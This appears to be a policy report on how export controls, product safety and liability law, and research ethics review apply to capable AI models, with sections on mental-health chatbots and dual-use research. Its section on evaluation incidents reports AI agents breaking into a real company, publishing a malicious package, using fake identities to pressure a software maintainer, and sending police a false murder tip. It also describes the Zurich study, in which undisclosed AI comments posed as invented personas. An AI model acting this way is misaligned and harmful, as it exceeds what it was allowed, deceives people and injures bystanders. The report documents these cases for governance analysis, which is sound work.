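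Export law did let the government act quickly and with legal force, whereas the president's 2 June executive order on AI relied on voluntary cooperation. If someone published a universal jailbreak for a model as capable as Mythos 5, shutting down public access within hours could prevent serious attacks. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. At the government's request, OpenAI had already given GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, on the day Mythos 5 came back.

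Such a shutdown affects only the models that US companies host. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) points out that the Chinese developer Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as something any business could download and run. The paper interprets the release as a response to the controls. Z.ai could not have built the model overnight, so at most it chose the timing and marketing in response, but customers who had just lost Fable 5 had an obvious reason to be interested.

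Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, asks whether a system built to control things can govern capabilities. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could try by identifying the technical features that concern it and publishing a temporary entry on the control list, so that every developer would face the same rule. The entry would be clearer than a private letter, but BIS would still need a way to measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold.

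## When does product safety law reach a general-purpose model?

Product safety law depends mostly on what a company sells and for what purpose, whereas export controls depend on who receives a model. Before a regulator can act under product safety law, it usually has to establish that the model, or the service built on it, counts as a product. To apply the strictest rules, it must also establish that the product has a regulated intended use, such as treating a disease.

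Suppose two services run on the same general-purpose model. One is a chatbot that its maker offers as an assistant for any task. Some users tell it about their depression, and it gives them advice. The other is an app that its maker sells as a treatment for depression. Both might give the same person the same answer, but most product safety law treats them very differently.

Many people use general chatbots for mental health. According to MedTech Dive, one study found that nearly a quarter of large language model users had used one for this purpose.

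### How the FDA identifies a medical device

In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, so the depression app qualifies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulates some non-AI digital therapies that patients use alongside their usual care. Their makers must validate the software, analyse its hazards, label it properly and run well-controlled clinical trials, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

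Some health software does not have to meet these requirements. In 2016 Congress changed the definition of a device to exclude software that is intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. FDA's guidance document *General Wellness* (January 2026) adds a policy of not enforcing the device rules against certain other low-risk products. How a maker describes a product can determine which rules apply to it.

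| How the maker offers the product | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| An assistant for any task | Outside the FDA's current oversight |
| Software to "manage stress" | Not a device, if it is low risk |
| Software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety" | The FDA does not enforce the device rules, if it is low risk |
| Software that "helps treat an anxiety disorder" | A device |

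The FDA's test for low risk fits chatbots poorly. The agency asks whether a product pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses technology that could endanger people without specific controls. Its examples of such technology are physical, such as lasers and radiation. A chatbot could seem to pass even if it gave terrible advice to someone in a suicidal crisis. The FDA also recommends checking whether it already regulates similar products, which would count against an app that closely resembles a digital therapy. But the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't specifically address AI-enabled products.

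The general chatbot might not qualify as a wellness product, because it will discuss bipolar disorder or medication with anyone who asks. That alone would not make it a device, because the FDA would still have to show that its maker intends it for a medical use.

### Can a maker disclaim a medical use?

A maker can't settle a product's intended use just by labelling it "not for medical use". The federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021) defines that use by the "objective intent" of the people responsible for the product's labelling. Evidence of that intent includes their statements and advertising, the product's design, and the circumstances in which they distribute it, such as their knowing that people use it for a purpose they don't advertise.

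When the FDA revised this regulation, some companies asked it to consider only promotional claims. The agency refused, explaining in the Federal Register (2021) that a claims-only test would let a company avoid regulation by leaving out a claim or making a false one. It cited a case in which people sold balloons of nitrous oxide in a car park at a rock concert. The sellers needed no label because buyers already knew what the gas was for. In another case, a court treated products labelled "incense" and "not for drug use" as drugs because their sellers meant them as substitutes for cocaine.

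The regulation limits how far the FDA can rely on a company's knowledge of how its device is used. If the FDA has authorised a device for one use, or exempted it from premarket notification, the device doesn't acquire a new intended use merely because the company knows that health care providers use it for something else. This wouldn't protect the maker of the general chatbot, because the chatbot has no authorised medical use and its users are mostly consumers.

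The FDA could therefore argue that the chatbot is a device. It could point to evidence that the maker knew from its logs that people ask for help with depression, or trained the model to respond with techniques from therapy. But the maker could reasonably reply that most people open a general chatbot for something else, whereas the nitrous oxide sellers had an obvious reason to expect that their customers wanted a drug. Training the model to respond well to distressed users may also show only that the maker wants to avoid harm. If that training made the maker a device manufacturer, companies would have a perverse incentive to avoid regulation by ignoring the problem.

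The FDA has challenged a wellness label on a more specific product, then relaxed its approach to that type of product. In July 2025 it warned WHOOP, a fitness wristband company, that a feature for estimating blood pressure was a medical device. WHOOP had presented the feature as a wellness tool, but the agency considered blood pressure inherently linked to diagnosing hypertension. Six months later, the new wellness guidance allowed such features if they met several conditions, including validated readings and no medical claims.

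### The FDA's work on generative AI

In November 2025 the FDA's digital health advisers met to discuss mental-health devices that use generative AI. The chair began by excluding broadly available AI tools from the discussion. The advisers were therefore left to consider products like the depression app, although several speakers warned about products like the general chatbot.

Academic researchers William Agnew and Desmond Ong presented evidence that general-purpose models could reinforce delusions and give dangerous answers to suicidal users. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described a grey area in which companies market a product for one purpose but people use it as a mental-health tool. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, however, reported that Therabot, a chatbot his team had built for therapy, reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised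 trial. His team had trained it on material written by experts, and staff monitored its conversations during the trial, so the results are weak evidence of what a general chatbot would do without those precautions.

The advisers considered a hypothetical prescription app for adults with major depression, then versions sold without a prescription. They thought the risk increased at each step, from treating people who already had a diagnosis to diagnosing and treating people who had none. They wanted evidence that the unsupervised versions could detect suicidality and rule out other conditions. A general chatbot is already available without a prescription to people with no diagnosis, but its maker doesn't have to supply that evidence because it doesn't claim that the chatbot diagnoses or treats anyone.

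On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The law firm Katten's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, says the paper covers products that already meet the legal definition of a device and in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. The paper therefore doesn't bring general chatbots under device regulation.

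Within those limits, the proposals address capability in detail. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a framework with two scales. One runs from software that only provides information to software that acts autonomously, and the other measures how much harm a wrong output could cause. The FDA is also considering assessments inspired by how doctors qualify. Developers would test a device's clinical knowledge, analytical ability and safety behaviour on standard benchmarks, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for instance by having clinicians judge its answers.

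These tests could reveal weaknesses that a review of the product's advertising would miss. But the FDA would evaluate the final product, as patients or clinicians are meant to use it, so if a company built the depression app on another company's model, reviewers would examine the app. They might still need information about the underlying model, so the FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily submit confidential "master files." Reviewers could consult these files without the developer revealing its secrets to the app's maker.

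The paper changes no rules. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency's page on the project, leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal authority. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two scales but wants the FDA to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. Provider groups want technology companies, rather than doctors, to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

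The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI. It has allowed some generative AI devices into a pilot that lets companies collect data from real use without first getting the usual authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", and many other companies are avoiding medical uses until the rules are clearer.

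### Consumer product law and talking toys

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most household goods in the United States. Its main statute generally excludes medical devices, so the depression app is a matter for the FDA. The general chatbot avoids that exclusion but may not be a consumer product, which the statute defines as an "article", or a component of one, that people use at home, at school or in recreation. A phone is clearly an article, but a chatbot that people reach through a website is much harder to fit into that definition.

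If a company puts the same model into a teddy bear, the CPSC has a clear basis for acting, because the bear is an article and the software that makes it talk is part of how it works. Before selling the bear, the company must have an independent laboratory test it against the federal toy standard and must certify that it complies. That standard deals with hazards such as small parts, magnets, batteries, flammable materials and toxic chemicals, so a laboratory could complete the required tests without checking what the bear says.

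The CPSC can also act after a product is sold. A company must report within 24 hours if it learns of a defect that could create a substantial product hazard, and the commission can seek a recall. If the bear told a child how to light a match and the child was burned, the commission could argue that the bear was defective. It would have a harder case if the bear encouraged an unhealthy emotional attachment, because the statute defines risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness.

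In November 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG reported on Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model. In PIRG's tests, the bear told researchers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics in detail. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models, which it could do because FoloToy relied on hosted access. FoloToy took the bear off sale for a time.

### Foreseeable use and intended purpose in the EU

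The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, depends less on the maker's stated purpose for a product. It requires consumer products to be safe under normal or "reasonably foreseeable" conditions of use. The maker of the general chatbot knows that some users will ask about depression, so it could not easily exclude that use from its safety assessment. Companies must also consider a product's evolving, learning and predictive functions where relevant, and the regulation's introductory text mentions risks to mental health from connected products.

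It is unclear whether the regulation covers a chatbot at all. It defines a product as an "item", including one supplied as part of a service, but doesn't say whether software on its own is an item. The talking bear is plainly an item. From August 2030, the EU's new Toy Safety Regulation will address such toys more specifically by requiring manufacturers to consider children's mental health when they assess digital toys.

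The EU's medical device rules depend on a device's intended purpose, which they define by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in its clinical evaluation. This gives the manufacturer's own words more weight than the American rule does. Under the EU rules, the depression app is a medical device, but the general chatbot normally is not.

That classification carries over into the EU's AI Act, which imposes its heaviest product requirements on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

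| Route | Which systems qualify | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses | Systems intended for certain uses in areas such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products | AI that is a safety component of a product such as a toy or medical device, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an independent safety assessment | 2 August 2028 |

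The original dates were August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed both. The depression app would probably be covered as a regulated product, because software that guides treatment usually needs an independent assessment under the medical device rules. The general chatbot probably wouldn't be covered by either route. Giving mental-health advice isn't a listed use, although a voice version intended to infer people's emotions from how they speak could qualify as emotion recognition, which is listed.

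A company can't avoid the high-risk rules by buying a general tool and giving it a new purpose. If a clinic offered the general chatbot as a treatment for depression, the clinic could become the system's "provider" and take on the main responsibility for it, though the original maker would have to cooperate in some circumstances. This works well when an identifiable organisation changes the purpose, but nobody takes on the provider's duties when millions of individuals decide to use a chatbot as a therapist.

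Some parts of the AI Act apply to the chatbot regardless of its intended purpose. The developer of its underlying model may have separate duties under the rules for general-purpose models. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if the system materially distorts their behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The maker need not have intended the distortion. But a regulator would have to show exploitation, and simply giving a bad answer would not normally qualify.

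### Garcia and product liability in US courts

Courts can hear a claim after a product harms someone, even if no regulator reviewed the product beforehand. Under US product liability law, a person can generally sue over a defective design or a missing warning without showing that the maker sold the product for a regulated purpose. The maker may be liable for harm from uses it could reasonably foresee.

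The leading AI case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after forming an intense attachment to a character on the company's chatbot app. The company offered its characters mainly as entertainment, so the app had no obvious medical purpose under the FDA's approach.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned design defects, such as inadequate age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Google remained in the case partly because Garcia had plausibly alleged that it supplied a component of the product.

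Judge Conway's distinction between design and content has a long history. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, though the book itself was. This distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot because its designers' choices affect what it says. If a chatbot encourages a depressed user to feel hopeless, the user can blame the content of the message or the design of a model that its maker trained to agree too readily.

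Garcia's case never reached trial. In January 2026 the parties, along with several other families who had sued over the same app, told the court they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. The 2025 ruling remains useful to later claimants, but it does not bind other courts. It decided only that the claims could go forward and left open whether the design was defective and whether it caused the boy's death.

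In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California over his conversations with ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. They alleged defective design and failure to warn, relying on the product's foreseeable use. In its response, OpenAI denied causing his death and pointed to its terms of use, which required parental consent for minors and prohibited using the service for self-harm.

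Disclaimers helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim in May 2025. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that the model could make mistakes, and on the fact that the journalist who received the answer did not believe it. That reasoning doesn't transfer easily to a person in crisis, because a warning that can help a journalist check a fact may do little for someone too distressed to judge the advice.

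### The new EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, whether the user installs it or reaches it over the internet. US courts are still deciding case by case whether software is a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

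Under the directive, a person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that its maker was negligent. The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. To decide whether a product is defective, courts consider its reasonably foreseeable use, its presentation, the needs of its intended users and its ability to keep learning after release. The maker can't exclude its liability by contract, though a disclaimer could be one factor in determining what safety people are entitled to expect.

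Suppose a user of the general chatbot develops a serious psychological injury after months of conversations that reinforced a delusion. The user would have to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them, which could be very difficult without access to the model or the company's test results. If the user presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the user shows that the defect or link is likely.

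The directive only partly solves the problem of harmful content. Its introductory text excludes information, such as the content of e-books, from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice similarly decided that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when the author meant minutes, and a reader was injured. A chatbot's maker could compare the chatbot's answers to that advice, but a user could reasonably respond that the software generated the answers and the software is a product.

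EU countries have until 9 December to put the directive into national law. A directive generally can't impose duties on a private company by itself, so users in a country that misses the deadline may not get all of the new protections, although its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. The old rules continue to cover products placed on the market before the new ones apply, so a court may have to decide whether a major update to an existing hosted chatbot makes it a new product.

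### Should general tools be left alone?

There are good reasons to reserve medical approval for products with a medical purpose. People also use search engines, notebooks and telephones to manage depression, and nobody expects the makers of those products to run clinical trials. A general chatbot has so many possible uses that its maker could never prove it effective for all of them. If one foreseeable medical use triggered full FDA review, the maker might block every conversation about mental health, including those that encourage people to see a doctor, and many of those people have no therapist.

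Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, argued to the FDA's advisers that well-designed wellness products could help people while posing little risk, and that the current framework already dealt with the main dangers. His company offers Ash, an app that supports people with stress and relationship problems, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But the shortage of mental-health care makes his argument worth taking seriously.

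Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research told the same meeting that the distinction between wellness tools and medical devices was flawed, because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. A company's description of its product stays the same when that happens. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as devices because many people already rely on them for support.

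Their objection is strongest where a maker knows about a common use, profits from it and still avoids responsibility for it. The maker of a general chatbot can study thousands of conversations about depression, so it can discover a pattern of harm much more easily than a notebook maker can. The present rules can also penalise candour, because a company that calls its app a treatment must produce clinical evidence, while a company with a similar model can attract the same users without making a medical claim.

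The two sides are partly arguing about different duties. Intended use is a sensible basis for requiring proof that a treatment works, because only some makers promise a treatment. But it is a poor basis for requiring basic precautions, such as testing how a chatbot responds to suicidal users and investigating reports of serious harm. Foreseeable use is a better basis for those, and the EU's general safety and liability rules already rely on it. California regulates companion chatbots more directly, and since January 2026 has required their operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs, with exceptions for products such as customer-service bots, so an operator can't avoid it just by making no health claims.

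Foreseeable use is a weaker reason to apply product safety law to a model like Mythos Preview, because the victim of an exploit is usually a third party and a criminal must decide to act on the model's answer before any damage occurs. The new EU directive doesn't reduce a maker's liability merely because a third party contributed to the harm, but the victim must still prove that the model was defective. That would be easier if the maker had released the model to the public with weak safeguards than if it had limited access to authorised defenders.

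## Why do research ethics boards miss most capability research?

Research ethics boards rarely review capability research because their job is to protect people who take part in studies, and most capability research has no participants. Ethics review would be a good time to ask whether a model could help someone write exploits or design a virus, since a board can stop a study before it begins. Product law usually starts to apply later, when a company offers something for sale.

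### Research and human subjects under the Common Rule

The main US research ethics rules, called the Common Rule because many federal departments share the same text, cover only research that the federal government conducts, supports or regulates (HHS, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). A university laboratory with a federal grant has to comply, while an AI company that tests its own model with its own money can usually choose whether to use a board.

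The rule defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A company that trains a model to sell is making a product, and when it tests the model to decide whether to release it, it mainly wants to learn about that one model. Neither activity clearly fits the definition. A published experiment comes closer to fitting it. For example, Carlini and colleagues arguably contributed to general knowledge about AI when they compared how often two models could exploit flaws in Firefox.

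Even then, the study would need a human subject, a living person the researchers learn about through contact or from identifiable private information. A tester who asks Mythos Preview to attack OpenBSD learns only about the model and the software.

People wrote most of the text that models learn from, but they seldom count as human subjects. Information is private only if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was observing them or that it would not become public. A public forum post usually fails that test, and the rule also exempts research that reuses publicly available identifiable information. Work on medical data can fall outside review too. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on X-rays, for example, might replace patients' names with codes. Marshall University's *Guide For Coded Private Information or Biological Specimens* explains that federal officials don't regard work on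 such data as human subjects research if the data wasn't collected for the project and the researchers can't readily identify the patients.

Many academics who study online posts don't mention an ethics board in their papers. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of the examined papers using Reddit data contained a term such as "institutional review board".

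Some capability research does have human subjects. A federally funded university might recruit volunteers, give half of them a model like Mythos Preview, and measure how much better that half does at finding flaws in practice software. But the study might still avoid a full review. The rule exempts brief, harmless interventions, such as having people solve puzzles, if the subjects are adults who agree beforehand and either the records protect their identity or disclosure would not damage them.

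### The instruction to ignore long-range effects

Even if the volunteer study got a full review, the board would have to leave out the risk that matters most to everyone else, which is how the findings might later be used. Section 46.111(a)(2) of the federal regulations requires the board to weigh the risks to subjects against any benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. But the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

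When deciding whether to approve the study, the board could therefore consider the public value of learning how much the model helps attackers, but not the risk that a criminal might read the paper and learn which prompts work best.

The instruction is sensible. The regulation gives the possible effect of research on public policy as an example. If boards could consider such effects, members who disliked the likely findings of a study on policing or immigration could block it by predicting that politicians would misuse the results. Five or ten people at a university would probably also struggle to forecast the uses of a discovery.

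For most capability research, the instruction about long-range effects makes no difference because the definition of a human subject already keeps the work away from boards. Federal agencies could change that without rewriting the definition. HHS's text lets an agency head require research that the agency funds or regulates to follow "some or all" of the rule, even if the rule would not otherwise cover it. An agency could use this power to send dangerous capability research to boards and drop the instruction. The boards would then need another standard for deciding how much risk to the public is too much.

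### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

A capability study is most likely to reach a board when researchers test a model on people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested how persuasive language models were by using them to post more than 1,700 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

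In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers said they posted from several accounts without disclosing that AI had written the comments, and read each comment first to check that it was not harmful. They admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments but thought the topic important enough to justify it. Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

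The researchers also personalised some replies, using AI to guess a user's age, race, gender, politics and location. According to iAfrica, they falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent. In a draft of the findings, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judged by how often users marked their view as changed. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, criticises the study for failing to control for bots, trolls and deleted posts, which makes that figure hard to rely on.

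An ethics committee had looked at the project in 2024. A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that the Reddit study was one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The university later told 404 Media that the committee had warned the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But its advice was not legally binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling the forum's users or moderators.

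The forum's moderators also allege, in a complaint quoted by Search Engine Journal, that the committee had approved arguments based on users' values and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. If the moderators are right, the committee never assessed one of the most intrusive parts of the experiment.

The moderators told the forum about the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The university at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed and called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised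 stricter reviews.

Under the Common Rule, a US board could have done more, because it can require changes or disapprove a study, and researchers have to accept its decision. The exemption for harmless interventions would not have applied, because the researchers deceived people who had not agreed to be misled. But the board can waive consent for research that poses minimal risk and could not practicably go ahead otherwise, so it might have accepted the argument that telling users would ruin the experiment. Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that participants need to know about a study's risks even when those risks are low.

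OpenAI had tested the same ability with discussions from the same forum without a similar dispute. It used a downloaded copy of old discussions, as the moderators pointed out to Retraction Watch, so it did not experiment on anyone without consent. That is ethically better, but it also means that a developer can learn that its model is highly persuasive without doing anything that would require an ethics board's review, even though such a model could later manipulate far more people than the Zurich team reached.

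Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, condemn the Zurich experiment but still want researchers to openly run experiments on such questions. The forum's moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first.

### Tests that reached real people and systems

In the Zurich experiment, the researchers set out to influence people. Some capability tests in 2026 affected outsiders whom nobody had meant to involve.

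Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills partly through capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a machine to retrieve hidden data. In several challenges built by an outside partner, Irregular, the prompt told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins at real organisations, which the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the attacks. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident from January.

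AISI, the British government's testing body, had deliberately connected its tests to the internet. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to learn what they could do in an attacker's hands. Over four days in July, its agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

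In a third kind of test, which did not involve hacking, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and perform tasks on randomly selected webpages. On one page, the model filled in a police form with an invented tip about an unsolved murder.

| Test | What the model did | Who was affected | What the test plan allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenge with Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target | The company, from which the model took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data | A simulated network with no internet access |
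| Capture-the-flag challenge with Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, a public software repository | Fifteen systems that ran the package, including one at a security company | A simulated network with no internet access |
| AISI's cyber test with Claude Mythos 5 | Created fake identities and pressed a software maintainer to approve malicious code | The maintainer, who rejected the code | Open internet access, with safeguards off |
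| Webpage tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police | The police, whose site marked it as spam | Live webpages, with no ban on submitting forms |

US ethics boards probably would not have had to review these tests. Anthropic is a private company, and AISI is a British public body. Even if the Common Rule had applied to both, the testers were studying the models rather than the people at the other end, who were bystanders.

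The software maintainer has the best claim to be a human subject. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the agent researched the people who ran an open-source project and tried to pressure one of them. A human researcher who did this to study how maintainers respond would clearly be interacting with a subject. But a well-known case suggests that boards take a narrow view. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of the Linux operating system to see whether they would accept it. The university's board decided that this was not human research, apparently because the researchers were studying the code review process. The Linux maintainers disagreed strongly enough to ban contributions from the whole university in 2021.

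The definition of a human subject can include living people whose identifiable private information a researcher obtains, even if the researcher never meets them, so it might cover the people in a customer database that a model broke into. But a board reviews the research plan, and the plan did not include the break-in.

A board could also have helped more in some cases than in others. A board reviewing the plan for a capture-the-flag challenge would have read that the model had no internet access, and would probably have approved it. Engineers could have discovered that this was wrong by checking the network. Anthropic says that validating the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped. By contrast, a reviewer could have questioned AISI's decision to allow internet access.

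The false tip was the easiest to foresee. Anthropic had told Haiku 4.5 not to log in, enter personal data or make purchases. However, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A reviewer without technical training could have asked who would receive forms submitted on randomly chosen websites.

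Ethics rules could also have helped after the tests. For studies that the Common Rule covers, boards must have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that pose risks to subjects "or others". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police learned of the July tip only when Anthropic told them in October. A duty to report such problems promptly would have given Anthropic a reason to look for them, though it would not have made the company find the tip sooner.

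Anthropic describes the cases in its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), including the police tip, as having minimal effects, and considers the hacking incidents much more serious. It has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations, set security requirements for partners who test unreleased models without safeguards, and given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate the four break-ins. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default. METR's investigation is independent, as an ethics board's review would be, but it began after the harm.

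### Biological research and computational work

Biology has a separate review process that covers misuse. Under US policy, "dual-use research of concern" is life sciences research that someone could readily misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or national security. University reviewers consider what would happen if someone misused the results, a question that ethics boards are supposed to set aside under the Common Rule.

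The policy relies on lists. The first version, from 2012, covered 15 agents and toxins, such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax, and seven types of experiment, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The policy applied only to projects that involved both a listed agent and a listed type of experiment. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy with many more agents and nine types of experiment. It also added a second, stricter category for work expected to make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic.

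These lists are easy to apply in a laboratory, where a scientist knows which virus an experiment uses and what it is meant to do to that virus, but they fit computational work badly. The 2024 policy did not require reviews of work done entirely on a computer. It only encouraged institutions to oversee computer models that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous new agent or a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential.

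Mythos 5's skill at predicting the assembly of a viral shell would probably have escaped review. Anthropic tested it on a harmless virus used in gene therapy, which is not a listed agent, and the test involved predictions rather than an experiment on a pathogen. The model had learned the skill in general training, which nobody would call a life sciences project. Anthropic also did not depend on federal research grants, which gave the policy much of its force.

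Researchers can use a model to propose toxic chemicals before anyone enters a laboratory. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company, reported reversing part of a drug-design model so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours the model proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted to be more toxic. The team didn't make any of the molecules, so the predictions remained untested. The experiment had no human subjects, and the biological policy didn't cover chemicals.

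The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The order also required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and the National Institutes of Health asked grant holders to identify projects that might qualify. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, so researchers still had to work under the order's funding pause and its definition of dangerous research.

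That definition is no better suited to AI models. It covers research that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible, and it lists seven outcomes of concern. It could cover a scientist who uses a model's design to alter a virus, but it does not obviously cover the company that trains the model. The order did ask for a strategy to govern research that receives no federal funding. This could matter more for AI developers than a longer list of viruses would, because they pay for most of their own research.

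Reviewers can still catch a dangerous design later if someone at a covered institution proposes to build it, and companies that make DNA can screen the order. But the developer can't learn beforehand from either check what its model can do, and the export rules already complicate the tests that would show this.

### The Menlo Report and Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Computer scientists have tried to bring outsiders into ethics review before. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for research on computers and networks. It was modelled on the 1979 Belmont Report, which gave US ethics boards their principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The Menlo Report added respect for law and the public interest.

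The Menlo Report's main contribution was to tell researchers to identify everyone their work could affect, including people who do not count as human subjects, and to weigh the potential harm to them. For example, computer security researchers may take over a network of hijacked machines to learn how criminals run it, without contacting the machines' owners. A mistake could damage those machines or expose the owners' data. A tester who followed the report's advice before connecting an agent to the internet would have to consider the software maintainers and website owners whom the agent could affect.

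The report did not create a review board or require anyone to comply. It has had influence mainly through academic conferences, such as USENIX Security, that ask authors to explain the ethics of their work. A conference can reject a paper only after the research is done, and it has no authority over a company that never submits one.

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review has more leverage because the university does not release certain grants until the review is complete. Applicants must describe the risks their project poses to society and explain how they will reduce them. A panel of faculty from different fields reads these statements and discusses the worrying ones with the researchers. The review is separate from the university's institutional review board, so the federal instruction to ignore long-range effects does not limit it.

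Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford evaluated the first year, when the panel reviewed 41 proposals to a large AI grant programme. Dual use was among the issues the panel raised most often, along with harm to minority groups, who was included in planning the research, and which groups were represented in datasets. Of the 26 researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

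The results are encouraging, but with so few answers, the share of researchers who felt an influence could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The researchers were describing their own behaviour, and nobody compared their projects with similar unreviewed ones. People who want more grants from the same programme also have a reason to be polite about it. The evaluation therefore shows that researchers will tolerate such a review and sometimes change their plans, but not that the review made society safer.

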